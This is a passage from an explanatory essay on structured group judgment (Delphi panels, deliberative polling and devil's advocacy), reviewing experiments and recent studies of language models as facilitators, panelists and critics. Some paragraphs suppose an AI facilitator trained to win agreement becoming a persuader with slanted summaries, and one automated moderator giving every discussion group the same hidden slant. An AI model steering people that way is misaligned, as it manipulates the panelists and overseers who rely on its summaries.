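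In an earlier RAND study, *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and then revised their answers. Telling people where their answer ranked within the group brought no improvement over giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to those figures made the revised answers significantly more accurate. It also led to more changes, whereas reasons had led to fewer in the 1996 experiment. In both studies, people revised better when they learned something about the question itself than when they learned only about each other.

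The improvement also depends on who changes their answers. In the 1996 experiment, as in the networks that Becker and his co-authors studied, the people whose first answers were most accurate changed them least. Delphi does not ensure this. If confident people keep their answers and unsure people change theirs, the panel improves only when the confident people know more. One study found that confident panelists changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panelists may read another member's confidence as a sign of status, and that a consensus can pressure people even when its members are anonymous.

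Giving people reasons doesn't guarantee that they will use them. Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. Each person gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level, and then read between six and 18 answers with reasons attached. The researchers had collected these answers beforehand and arranged them so that two-thirds always contradicted the reader's own. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the worse roughly balanced changes for the better, so accuracy did not improve overall. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but this did not make them significantly more accurate.

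This looks like stubbornness, but the study's design makes it hard to tell. Most participants began with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, and the researchers showed each participant a majority for the opposite of their own answer. That majority was therefore usually wrong, and people who ignored it were usually right to do so. Worryingly, participants who began with a wrong answer also mostly kept it, although two-thirds of what they read supported the right one. Participants also couldn't move part of the way, as Ana and Eva did, because the questions were yes-or-no.

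### How a facilitator can steer the panel

Controlled feedback protects panelists from each other's influence, but it gives the facilitator control over what they learn. A 1977 experiment tested what happens when the facilitator lies. Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for a master's degree in business, took part in a Delphi exercise with thirty statements about matters of fact. One group received falsified statistics about the panel's answers on fifteen of the statements, and the other group received them on the other fifteen, so for every statement the experimenter could compare officers who had seen false figures with officers who had not.

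The officers' estimates moved towards the values the experimenter wanted, and further rounds strengthened the effect. A similar exercise with other officers, on questions of value, was also highly successful. The false figures changed how far the answers converged and how stable they became. Facilitators use stability as the signal to stop, so a panel can finish with its answers settled around a fabricated number.

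Expertise gives little protection against misleading group feedback. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, and gave them deceptive figures as the group's response. Most moved their estimates towards those figures, although nothing justified doing so. Here too, the effect grew with each round.

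The Air Force officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, while most of Tolon's panelists became more confident. Facilitators and panelists therefore can't rely on a loss of confidence as a sign that something is wrong. Both experiments used false statistics, but neither tested false or slanted reasons. Reasons would give a persuader more opportunity to mislead, because a summary of reasons leaves far more room for selection than a median does.

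In the coding tool example, a facilitator who wanted a low estimate could report a first-round median of 5% instead of 8%. A subtler facilitator could report the true median but summarise Eva's point as "one panelist has concerns about passwords", leaving out that a quarter of the programs had failed. Eva might notice the omission, but the other panelists could not. Anonymity makes this worse, because panelists who don't know each other can't compare what they wrote.

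The facilitator also writes the questions, and their phrasing can change the answers. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 American survey in which 96% of respondents said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said yes when asked whether that freedom extended to letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. The facilitator also decides when to stop and may choose the panel.

Delphi thus requires panelists to trust the facilitator rather than each other. This helps a panel worried about forceful colleagues if the facilitator has no stake in the answer, but it helps little if the facilitator is trying to sway the panel or relies for the summary on someone who is.

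A simple way to fix part of the problem is for the facilitator to post every estimate and written reason, without names, where the whole panel sees the same copy. Each panelist can then check their own entry, and anyone can recompute the median. As long as everyone knows how many people are on the panel, this would expose altered figures, invented panelists and trimmed reasons. It would not fix a slanted question or a hand-picked panel, and with many panelists it would bring back the reading that summaries are meant to reduce.

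### Adding discussion

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets panelists question one another more directly. Each expert first studies the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss why the estimates differ, what evidence they have and whether they have understood the question in the same way. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree at any point.

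Discussion would have let Ana ask Eva straight away which programs she had audited, instead of waiting for another round. It also reduces the facilitator's control, because panelists can notice that a summary has left something out. But people who speak well can again sway those who don't, and a panelist may reveal which estimate was theirs by defending it. The second private estimate limits these problems, since nobody has to announce whether they changed their mind. IDEA closely resembles the nominal group technique, and comparisons of that technique with Delphi have had mixed results, so there is no strong reason to expect discussion to make a panel more or less accurate.

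### AI systems as facilitators and panelists

Much of a facilitator's work is reading comments, looking up references and writing summaries, which language models can do quickly. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) tested an AI system in part of this role. Fifty clinicians, researchers and patient representatives rated 28 statements about medicines based on RNA, the molecule used in some Covid vaccines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panelists who rated it agreed with it. Those that failed went back for revision and a second vote.

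The panelists had been randomly split into two groups of 25. For one group, human reviewers read the comments and rewrote the failed statements. For the other, an AI system read the comments, searched a fixed collection of documents and drafted new wording with citations. Two researchers checked each AI draft before it went out.

In the group with human revision, the number of statements that passed rose from 20 to 26, and in the group with AI revision it rose from 13 to 24. The AI group gained more, but it also had more failed statements to revise, apparently because its members were more critical from the start. Six of eight failed statements (75%) passed after human revision and 11 of 15 (73%) after AI revision, so the two methods did about equally well. Nello concludes that the AI system substantially reduced manual work, but the study did not measure working time or cost.

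The study also measured agreement, and nobody checked whether the revised statements were more accurate. A revision can win votes by adding good evidence, by claiming less, or by putting the same weak claim more persuasively. An AI facilitator trained to get statements past a 75% agreement threshold would have an incentive to do all three, which would make it a persuader. The two researchers who checked the drafts were the safeguard against this, but the study did not test them with deliberately misleading drafts.

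Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced all the human participants with language models. Five copies of one model, each told to play a different kind of expert, gave estimates with reasons. Another model summarised these without names, and the five then revised their estimates. The advantage is speed, since a three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months. Model panels are also easy to rerun. In one exercise on ransomware, most of the model panelists misread a question about ransom payments. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again.

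To test accuracy, they used published results showing how often various AI systems succeed at computer-security tasks. They hid one result at a time and had the panel estimate it from the rest. With two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. These tests used a single round, with no summary or revision, so they show that a statistical group of language models can estimate such figures well, but not whether the Delphi procedure adds anything.

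Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds only when comparing the models with panels of human experts, on questions with no known answers. One set of questions was about how likely people were to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement is evidence of GPT-5.1's accuracy only to the extent that the human panel was right.

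Some evidence comes from questions with known answers. Nello describes DeLLMphi, a 2025 system in which several language models revised their forecasts after feedback from a model acting as mediator. It did better than other arrangements of language models and closed about a quarter of the gap between ordinary forecasters and the best human forecasters.

*Scalable Delphi* also shows how feedback can produce agreement without much independent support. In the ransomware exercise, different expert roles played by the same model gave first-round estimates about 2.4 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap fell to 0.5 points. The same role played by two different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to one panelist than to five, and their final agreement is a poor measure of how certain the answer is. Lorenz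 and Fritz recommend looking instead at the first-round spread and at disagreement between different models. They did not test a mediator that slants its summaries, so the closest evidence of what one could do still comes from the false statistics given to the Air Force officers and to Tolon's panelists.

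## Deliberative polling

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of the public the same questions before and after they spend a few days reading about an issue, discussing it and questioning experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method to estimate what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Unlike Delphi, which keeps experts apart to protect them from forceful colleagues, deliberative polling puts people in a room together and tries to control the conditions under which they talk.

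### The procedure

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how the method worked at America in One Room, a gathering of US voters in 2019:

1. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of registered voters.
2. Before seeing any material, the voters rated a list of policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
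3. They received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Subject experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked it for accuracy and balance.
4. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups of about 13. A moderator took each group through the arguments on both sides and invited members to add their own.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Groups could also send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event.
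6. The voters filled in the same survey again, in confidence. A control group answered both surveys but received no briefing and had no organised discussions.

Most of these elements correspond to one of the routes of undue influence.

| Element | Influence it should limit or reveal |
|---|---|
| Random sample, random groups | One-sided selection, since friends and allies tend to know the same arguments |
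| Survey before the briefing | Order of exposure, since it records what people thought before the briefing could shape their view |
| Arguments for and against | One-sided selection |
| Proposals without the names of candidates or parties | Source |
| Trained moderators | Social pressure from confident members |
| Experts who disagree | Source, since no single authority goes unanswered |
| Confidential final survey, no votes or shows of hands | Social pressure |

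Deliberative polling does not address changes in the criteria participants use to judge a policy. A participant may begin by judging refugee policy on its cost and end by judging it on compassion, but the survey records only that the rating changed.

The discussion seems to be essential. In earlier polls that measured the steps separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and his co-authors explain this with the psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between reasoning to defend a side and reasoning to get the answer right. Kunda found that people aim for accuracy more when they expect to justify their judgments or think those judgments will affect somebody. Having to agree on a question for an expert gives group members both reasons to be careful.

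### America in One Room

The event took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. It drew 526 voters, of whom 523 completed it, and the control group had 844. The participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each one, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats had chosen the other. In addition, most members of each party who took a position were on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme. The table shows average ratings for five of these proposals before and after the weekend.

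| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
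| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.61 → 4.58 | 6.35 → 6.49 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

Some of these changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the bond fell from 62% to 21%. But the parties rarely moved toward each other. In the first four rows, both moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one moved further.

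Published counts of the result differ slightly. The 2021 paper states that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, although its averages show a narrower gap on 23. It counts 19 of the changes as statistically significant, including the one on the trade agreement, where the narrowing was small enough to be chance but both parties ended up in favour. The researchers found 20 significant changes when they compared the voters with the control group, and later accounts use this figure. It is the most informative of the three because it allows for anything that shifted opinion across the country that month. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

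The voters who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of that was bound to happen, since a person at the end of a scale can't move further out. But the difference between these voters and people at the ends of the scale in the control group was significant on every proposal.

Voters also came to like the other party more. Democrats' average warmth rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group barely changed.

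### How long the changes lasted

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend in Dallas, the average had moved left on four of the five issues and right on the economy. By July, people had largely returned to their earlier positions. A small change remained, but it appeared to vanish once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group.

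*The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes the remaining change as significant compared with the control group. This conflicts with the paper it summarises, which is the better authority. The one-year survey did not repeat the policy questions, so nobody knows whether opinions reverted further.

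In October 2020, a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among people who had gone to Dallas and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting increase in political engagement. Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more inclined to think their own opinions worth hearing. The researchers checked whether dropout had made the two groups differ in age, education or party, and found no sign that it had. It remains odd that a weekend of policy discussion had so little lasting effect on policy views but such a large one on the choice of candidate.

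Fishkin and his co-authors argue that the reversion doesn't undermine the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable if somebody acts on the result right away. But the effect of the AI chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also faded with time. Apparently an opinion can fade whether people reached it by weighing both sides or were talked into it, so fading is little evidence of how they formed it.

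### Like-minded groups

The main argument against relying on discussion is group polarization, the tendency of a group to end up with a more extreme version of the view its members already held. In Cass Sunstein's *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, the legal scholar gives three explanations for it:

- Members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side, so those are the arguments they hear.
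- People like to see themselves, and be seen, in a certain way. Someone who thinks of herself as a firm supporter of gun control may move further when she finds that everyone around her is at least as firm.
- Agreement makes people more confident, and more confident people take more extreme positions.

The first explanation is that the balance of arguments people hear can shift their views, even without social pressure. Suppose each supporter of a proposal can think of three arguments for it and one against, and each opponent can think of the reverse. Six supporters who share all their arguments will hear 18 in favour and six against, while a group of three supporters and three opponents will hear 12 of each. Even if everyone in the first group were honest and open-minded, the discussion would still push them further towards the proposal.

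In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, the conservatives became more conservative, and members of each group became more alike in their views. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that this happened even in the opinions people gave anonymously.

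The result for anonymous opinions matters for deliberative polling, which relies on a confidential final survey to remove social pressure. Confidentiality can't help participants whose views have changed because of what they heard or didn't hear.

### Evidence from 21 polls

A much larger body of data shows little of this drift in deliberative polls. It covers 21 polls held in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases. Every opinion sits on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and three measures describe how a group changed:

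- Its members became more alike if the standard deviation of their opinions, a measure of spread, went down.
- It became more extreme if its average moved away from 0.5 on the side where it started. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.65 has become more extreme by 0.05, while one that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 has become more moderate by the same amount.
- It moved towards its advantaged members if its average shifted in the direction of their starting average. Advantaged here means male, or above the poll's median in education or income.

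| Change | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Members became more alike | 59.5% | Spread fell by 0.013 |
| Group became more extreme | 45.4% | 0.022 towards moderation |
| Group moved towards advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | Between 0.015 away from them and 0.008 towards them |

The second and third shares are both slightly below half. They would be well above half if discussion regularly pushed groups to extremes or let the better-off dominate. The average changes are tiny, and most individual cases are close to them, so the averages are not small because of strong shifts in opposite directions cancelling out.

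These figures rule out a regular, strong distortion, but they are weaker evidence that people weighed the arguments well. Careless answers would also send about half the groups each way. They might also produce the slight moderation, because a group that scores above neutral partly by luck in the first survey will tend to score a little lower in the second. But carelessness can't easily explain why opinion on the average issue shifted by 0.092 on the scale, since random errors mostly cancel out in an average. People did change their minds, and usually not in the direction that group polarization predicts.

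The most obvious reason for the contrast with Colorado is that the Colorado groups came from cities that leaned heavily one way, whereas a random sample divided at random usually gives each group members on both sides. The briefing also supplies arguments that a group might otherwise lack. Organizers never ask participants for a joint decision, and moderators discourage them from announcing which option they prefer during the discussion. A participant can say that a carbon tax would raise heating bills without declaring that she opposes it, so others have no declared majority to join.

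Neither set of evidence varies these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unclear. The anonymous opinions in Colorado suggest that confidentiality contributes less than the mix of people and arguments. A secret ballot therefore could not make up for the narrow mix on an overseer panel drawn entirely from the company that built the AI system.

### Tables chosen by chance

Comparing Colorado with deliberative polls means comparing different people, topics and procedures. Town hall meetings on the US budget deficit, held in 19 cities on 26 June 2010, allowed a cleaner test. The organiser, AmericaSpeaks, recruited nearly 3,000 people through local groups, aiming to match the make-up of each community. It seated them at random at tables of about ten, each with a moderator, and gave them balanced reading material. Participants rated six ways of cutting the deficit when they arrived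 and again, privately, before they left.

Some tables had more conservatives than others by chance. Any systematic link between the initial views of a person's tablemates and that person's change of opinion must therefore come from sitting at that table. Friendship can't explain the link because people didn't choose their seats, and careless survey answers can't explain it either.

Participants' views shifted toward the political leaning of their table, and the effect was large among moderates. Neither conservatives nor liberals responded especially strongly to people who shared their ideology. Participants who thought their table's discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their original leanings.

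The researchers took this as evidence against group polarization, but they tested for one form of it, in which partisans react more strongly to their own side than other people do. If everyone moves in proportion to the ideological balance of their table, a table full of conservatives can still become more conservative, which would count as polarization under Sunstein's broader definition.

The result is also a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a single small group. Two people with the same views could read the same material and leave with different opinions because they were randomly assigned to different tables, each of which in effect heard a one-sided selection of arguments. These differences largely cancel out across hundreds of tables, which is one reason deliberative polls use many groups and count individual answers. A panel of five overseers who talk only to each other has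 no other groups to balance out its bias.

### Changed opinions and better opinions

Opinions about refugees or the minimum wage can't be scored against a correct answer. In the 21-poll analysis, the ideal attitude is the one a person would hold with unlimited information and time to think. If *A* is their present attitude and *A*\* is the ideal one, both between 0 and 1, the quality of the present attitude is 1 − |*A* − *A*\*|. Suppose someone moves from 0.7 to 0.5. The quality rises from 0.7 to 0.9 if their ideal attitude is 0.4, but falls from 0.8 to 0.6 if it is 0.9. The surveys would look identical in both cases because nobody can observe *A*\*.

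The evidence on both sides of the dispute shows that opinions changed, but not whether they improved. Partisans who move closer together may be correcting their prejudices or giving up a sound position. Groups that become more extreme may be right to do so, and Sunstein himself concedes that greater extremism is sometimes good. The 28-point lead for Biden could reflect better-informed voters or the lasting influence of a weekend of persuasion.

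Researchers can score factual knowledge, but people who know more facts don't necessarily judge better. In the follow-up to America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues asked participants which party controlled each house of Congress. Scores hadn't risen by the end of the weekend in Dallas but were higher ten months later, which suggests that participants had started paying more attention to politics but doesn't show that they had weighed the arguments at the event correctly. None of these projects assigned anyone to argue for a wrong answer, so they can't show how often deliberation would have protected people from one.

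### Who writes the briefing

Random samples and mixed groups limit participants' influence on one another, but everyone reads the same briefing. Its writer has much the same power as a Delphi facilitator who controls the feedback. The writer chooses which proposals appear, which arguments count as the strongest on each side and which facts support them. A proposal left out of the briefing will probably get little discussion, and a missing argument comes up only if a participant or an expert happens to know it.

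Giving each side equal space in a briefing doesn't guarantee balance, because some positions are easier to argue for. Sunstein describes an experiment on juries setting punitive damages, in which jurors who wanted a higher award had a built-in advantage in discussion that a briefing with one page for each side would not have removed. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had favoured beforehand.

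America in One Room shows how hard it is to detect slanted material after a deliberation has ended. Opinion moved strongly in favour of immigrants and refugees, even though the organisers tried to balance the briefing and the expert panels. Either the case for openness was stronger once people heard it properly, or the material favoured it in a way the committee missed. The control group can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that the weekend as a whole had an effect. More participants wouldn't help either, since a slanted briefing would mislead all of them in the same direction.

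Organisers could test how much participants' opinions depend on who writes the briefing by having two independent teams write briefings on the same question and giving each version to a random half of the groups. They could then compare the two halves' final opinions. This would not reveal an omission that both teams made, and shared omissions would be a real risk if both teams relied on the same AI system for research.

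Moderators have some of the same power, because they decide which arguments to bring up and when to move on. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing when a conversation partner told them something false.

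Fishkin and colleagues also describe online video discussions run by an automated moderator, which save the cost of flights and hotels and could let far more people take part. With about 40 human moderators, as in Dallas, one moderator's bias affects only one group, and different biases may partly cancel out. A single automated moderator could give every group the same slant, and participants who compared notes afterwards would find nothing unusual.

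## Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the option the group prefers, whatever their own view of it. Deliberative polls get opposing arguments from a mixed sample of people and from experts who disagree. A devil's advocate is meant to provide them in groups where everyone leans the same way and nobody has a reason to look for objections. Janis recommended the role as a protection against groupthink.

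### The original office

Devil's advocacy takes its name from an office in canonization, the process by which the Catholic Church declares someone a saint. *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907) traces the first formal mention of the office, officially titled Promoter of the Faith, to the papacy of Leo X (1513–21). The holder had to write down every possible argument against a candidate, even ones that seemed slight. From 1631, no act in the process was valid unless he or a deputy took part.

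Supporters of a candidate for sainthood had to answer the devil's advocate's objections, and sometimes they couldn't. According to Molinari's encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, the Church abandoned several promising cases for this reason. In the cases that succeeded, the objections forced supporters to examine the candidate's life more thoroughly.

*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) reformed the canonization process after bishops had asked for a simpler one. The Promoter of the Faith now chairs and votes in the meeting of theologians who study the case. The Church has since heard from at least one sincere opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud. It invited him to argue against her when it was considering her for sainthood, then decided that his argument was irrelevant.

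The original office of devil's advocate had powers that the modern version usually lacks. Its holder was a specialist who worked in writing on cases that could last for decades, and who could hold up a case with a single objection that nobody could answer. When a colleague plays devil's advocate for the last ten minutes of a meeting, the group can ignore the objections.

### Counter-plans and sincere dissent

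Devil's advocacy is easy to confuse with dialectical inquiry and authentic dissent. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group develops a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the whole group then debates both plans. In authentic dissent, someone disagrees because they believe the group is wrong.

| Method | What happens on the panel |
|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | The chair tells Ana to attack the plan. She argues that the tests skip the code that handles passwords, but she doesn't have to propose anything else. |
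| Dialectical inquiry | Ana and Ben assume that the tests miss serious flaws. They write a plan to release the tool only for code that doesn't handle passwords, and the panel debates it against the original plan. |
| Authentic dissent | Ana thinks the tool is unsafe and says so without anyone asking her to. |

The management researcher Richard Cosier saw the counter-plan as the fundamental difference between the two structured methods. He suggested that a devil's advocate might bring the same benefits without a counter-plan, which would save the group a lot of work.

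### The management experiments

Research on these methods began with a 1969 study of dialectical inquiry by Richard Mason. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since then. Case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because a company that tries dialectical inquiry on a real decision can rarely find out what it would have decided without it. But most participants were students, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments left out leadership, which clearly played a part in the field studies.

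Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better results than the "expert approach", in which decision-makers receive only a recommendation. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), Valacich and Schwenk gave groups a business case to solve. Groups that used devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

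Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than seeking consensus, with no difference between the two. Managers who used them also reported rethinking their assumptions more, but they accepted their group's decision less. Lower acceptance is a drawback for a company that needs everyone to carry out the plan, but it matters less on a panel of overseers, where some remaining doubt may be healthy.

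A strategy case has no known correct answer, so raters have to judge the quality of each recommendation, and they may prefer one that mentions more risks even if the underlying choice is no wiser. Other experiments asked people to predict a quantity from several clues, so researchers could score accuracy. But those tasks are much simpler than judging a plan, and nobody in them tries to persuade participants of a wrong answer.

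### Nemeth's two experiments

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that someone playing devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter. She and her colleagues published two experiments on the question in 2001, and she describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, participants believed they were discussing a personal injury case with three other people. Partitions separated them, and they communicated only by computer, but the messages from the others were preprogrammed. The group had to choose one of eight ranges of compensation for pain and suffering, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers had picked a case in which everyone would favour a low sum, and every participant started below $150,000.

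The first ballot showed each participant that two of the others agreed with them. The remaining person, B, behaved differently in each of the three conditions:

- B also agreed, so there was no dissent.
- B argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion.
- B made exactly the same arguments, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and classified each as internal if the participant had come up with it, or external if it paraphrased the case material or another person's comment. They also recorded whether each thought supported the participant's own position or considered both sides.

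Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had the most internal thoughts and weighed the two sides fairly evenly. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of their original position. Nemeth concluded that devil's advocacy can backfire, because people who answer a devil's advocate seem to convince themselves that they were right.

The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if the critic believes what they are arguing. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same prepared comments in every condition. She was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to match the majority's, or known to match the position she had to argue. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

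Participants who faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly. A critic lost her effect when the experimenter assigned her the role, even if she believed her arguments and her colleagues knew it.

Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and a longer list of solutions doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. Nemeth's account of the first experiment also compares the supporting thoughts under devil's advocacy only with those under sincere dissent, so it shows that a role-player is a poor replacement for a real dissenter, but not that a role-player is worse than no critic.

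### Groups that already disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, used people who really disagreed, whereas Nemeth's dissenters followed a script. They asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences and put them into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others two members disagreed with the third. Only some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy.

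The researchers looked at whether groups mainly sought information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who encounter disagreement become less sure of their choice and more willing to look at evidence against it. A panel of overseers that agrees from the start can therefore end up with one-sided evidence even if nobody is trying to persuade it.

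*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study escalation, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role may therefore work best when it gives a minority permission to press a point it already holds, although this experiment can't confirm that explanation. Less escalation is not always better, since an investment that has lost money can still be the best one available.

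A panel can use these findings if its members write down private answers first, because the answers show whether anyone really disagrees. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the chair should then ask any dissenter to explain their own view, without calling them the devil's advocate.

### Why an assigned objection counts for less

Groups have some reason to give sincere critics more weight than assigned ones, because an objection nobody asked for is itself evidence of a flaw. Suppose 30 out of 100 release plans have a serious flaw, and a competent reviewer sincerely objects to 80% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones. That makes 24 objections to flawed plans and 14 to sound ones, so an objection raises the chance that a plan is flawed from 30% to 24 ÷ 38, or about 63%. An assigned critic objects to all 100 plans, so the fact that they objected leaves the chance at 30%.

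The value of devil's advocacy then depends on what the critic says, and people may give that less attention than it deserves. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth points out that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Colleagues can't change the role-player's mind, so they have less reason to engage.

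The critic may also not try very hard. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that a devil's advocate gains little by pressing the case and so often lets the majority win. An employee who points out a fatal flaw in a colleague's project may make an enemy, and can do what the chair asked by raising two minor points and accepting the reply.

A weak critic is dangerous if the group treats its decision as tested. Of the same 100 plans, 30 are flawed. If the critic finds the flaw in only 20% of those and never raises a false alarm, it catches 6 flawed plans and lets 24 through, along with the 70 sound ones. A plan that survives still has a 24 ÷ 94 chance of being flawed, or about 26%. If the critic found 90% of the flaws, the chance would be 3 ÷ 73, or about 4%. In both cases the panel will record that it considered the objections and answered them. A group that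 starts with a 30% risk and then acts as if the weak critic had reduced it to 4% would have been safer with no critic and its original caution.

### When nobody disagrees

The best defence of the role is that a chair can appoint a critic even when no one sincerely dissents. The management experiments mostly compared devil's advocacy with having no critic, and they suggest that the role often helps. Nemeth's results are compatible with this, since she was mainly testing whether an appointed critic could match a sincere dissenter.

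Her method also left out much of what a good critic can contribute. Both kinds of dissenter had to make identical arguments, so the role-player couldn't investigate and find a flaw that nobody had noticed. In the coding tool example, Ana's evidence that the tests skip password code is just as good if she found it only because the chair told her to look.

Nemeth herself praises one form of assigned criticism. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital have researched and chosen a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then have to defend the memo under questioning. She calls this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent. Like the Church's old procedure, it is slow, written and hard to dismiss. Nemeth gives no figures on whether it improves the firm's returns.

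The Business Standard extract favors giving roles to experts who bring different knowledge or perspectives. An overseer panel could do this by including a security engineer from outside the company, who is likely to have objections of her own.

### AI systems as critics

A language model can play devil's advocate without making enemies or getting tired. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making Through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that added one to groups already receiving recommendations from another AI model. The experiment found some evidence that a devil's advocate that argued against the recommendations helped groups rely on them more appropriately.

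The most encouraging result so far comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 138 groups of three did a hidden profile task, in which members had to pool scattered facts to find the best of three job candidates. After each new message in the group chat, GPT-5 scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message in favour of an alternative. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the system wrote and sent that message. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without objections. GPT-5 had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

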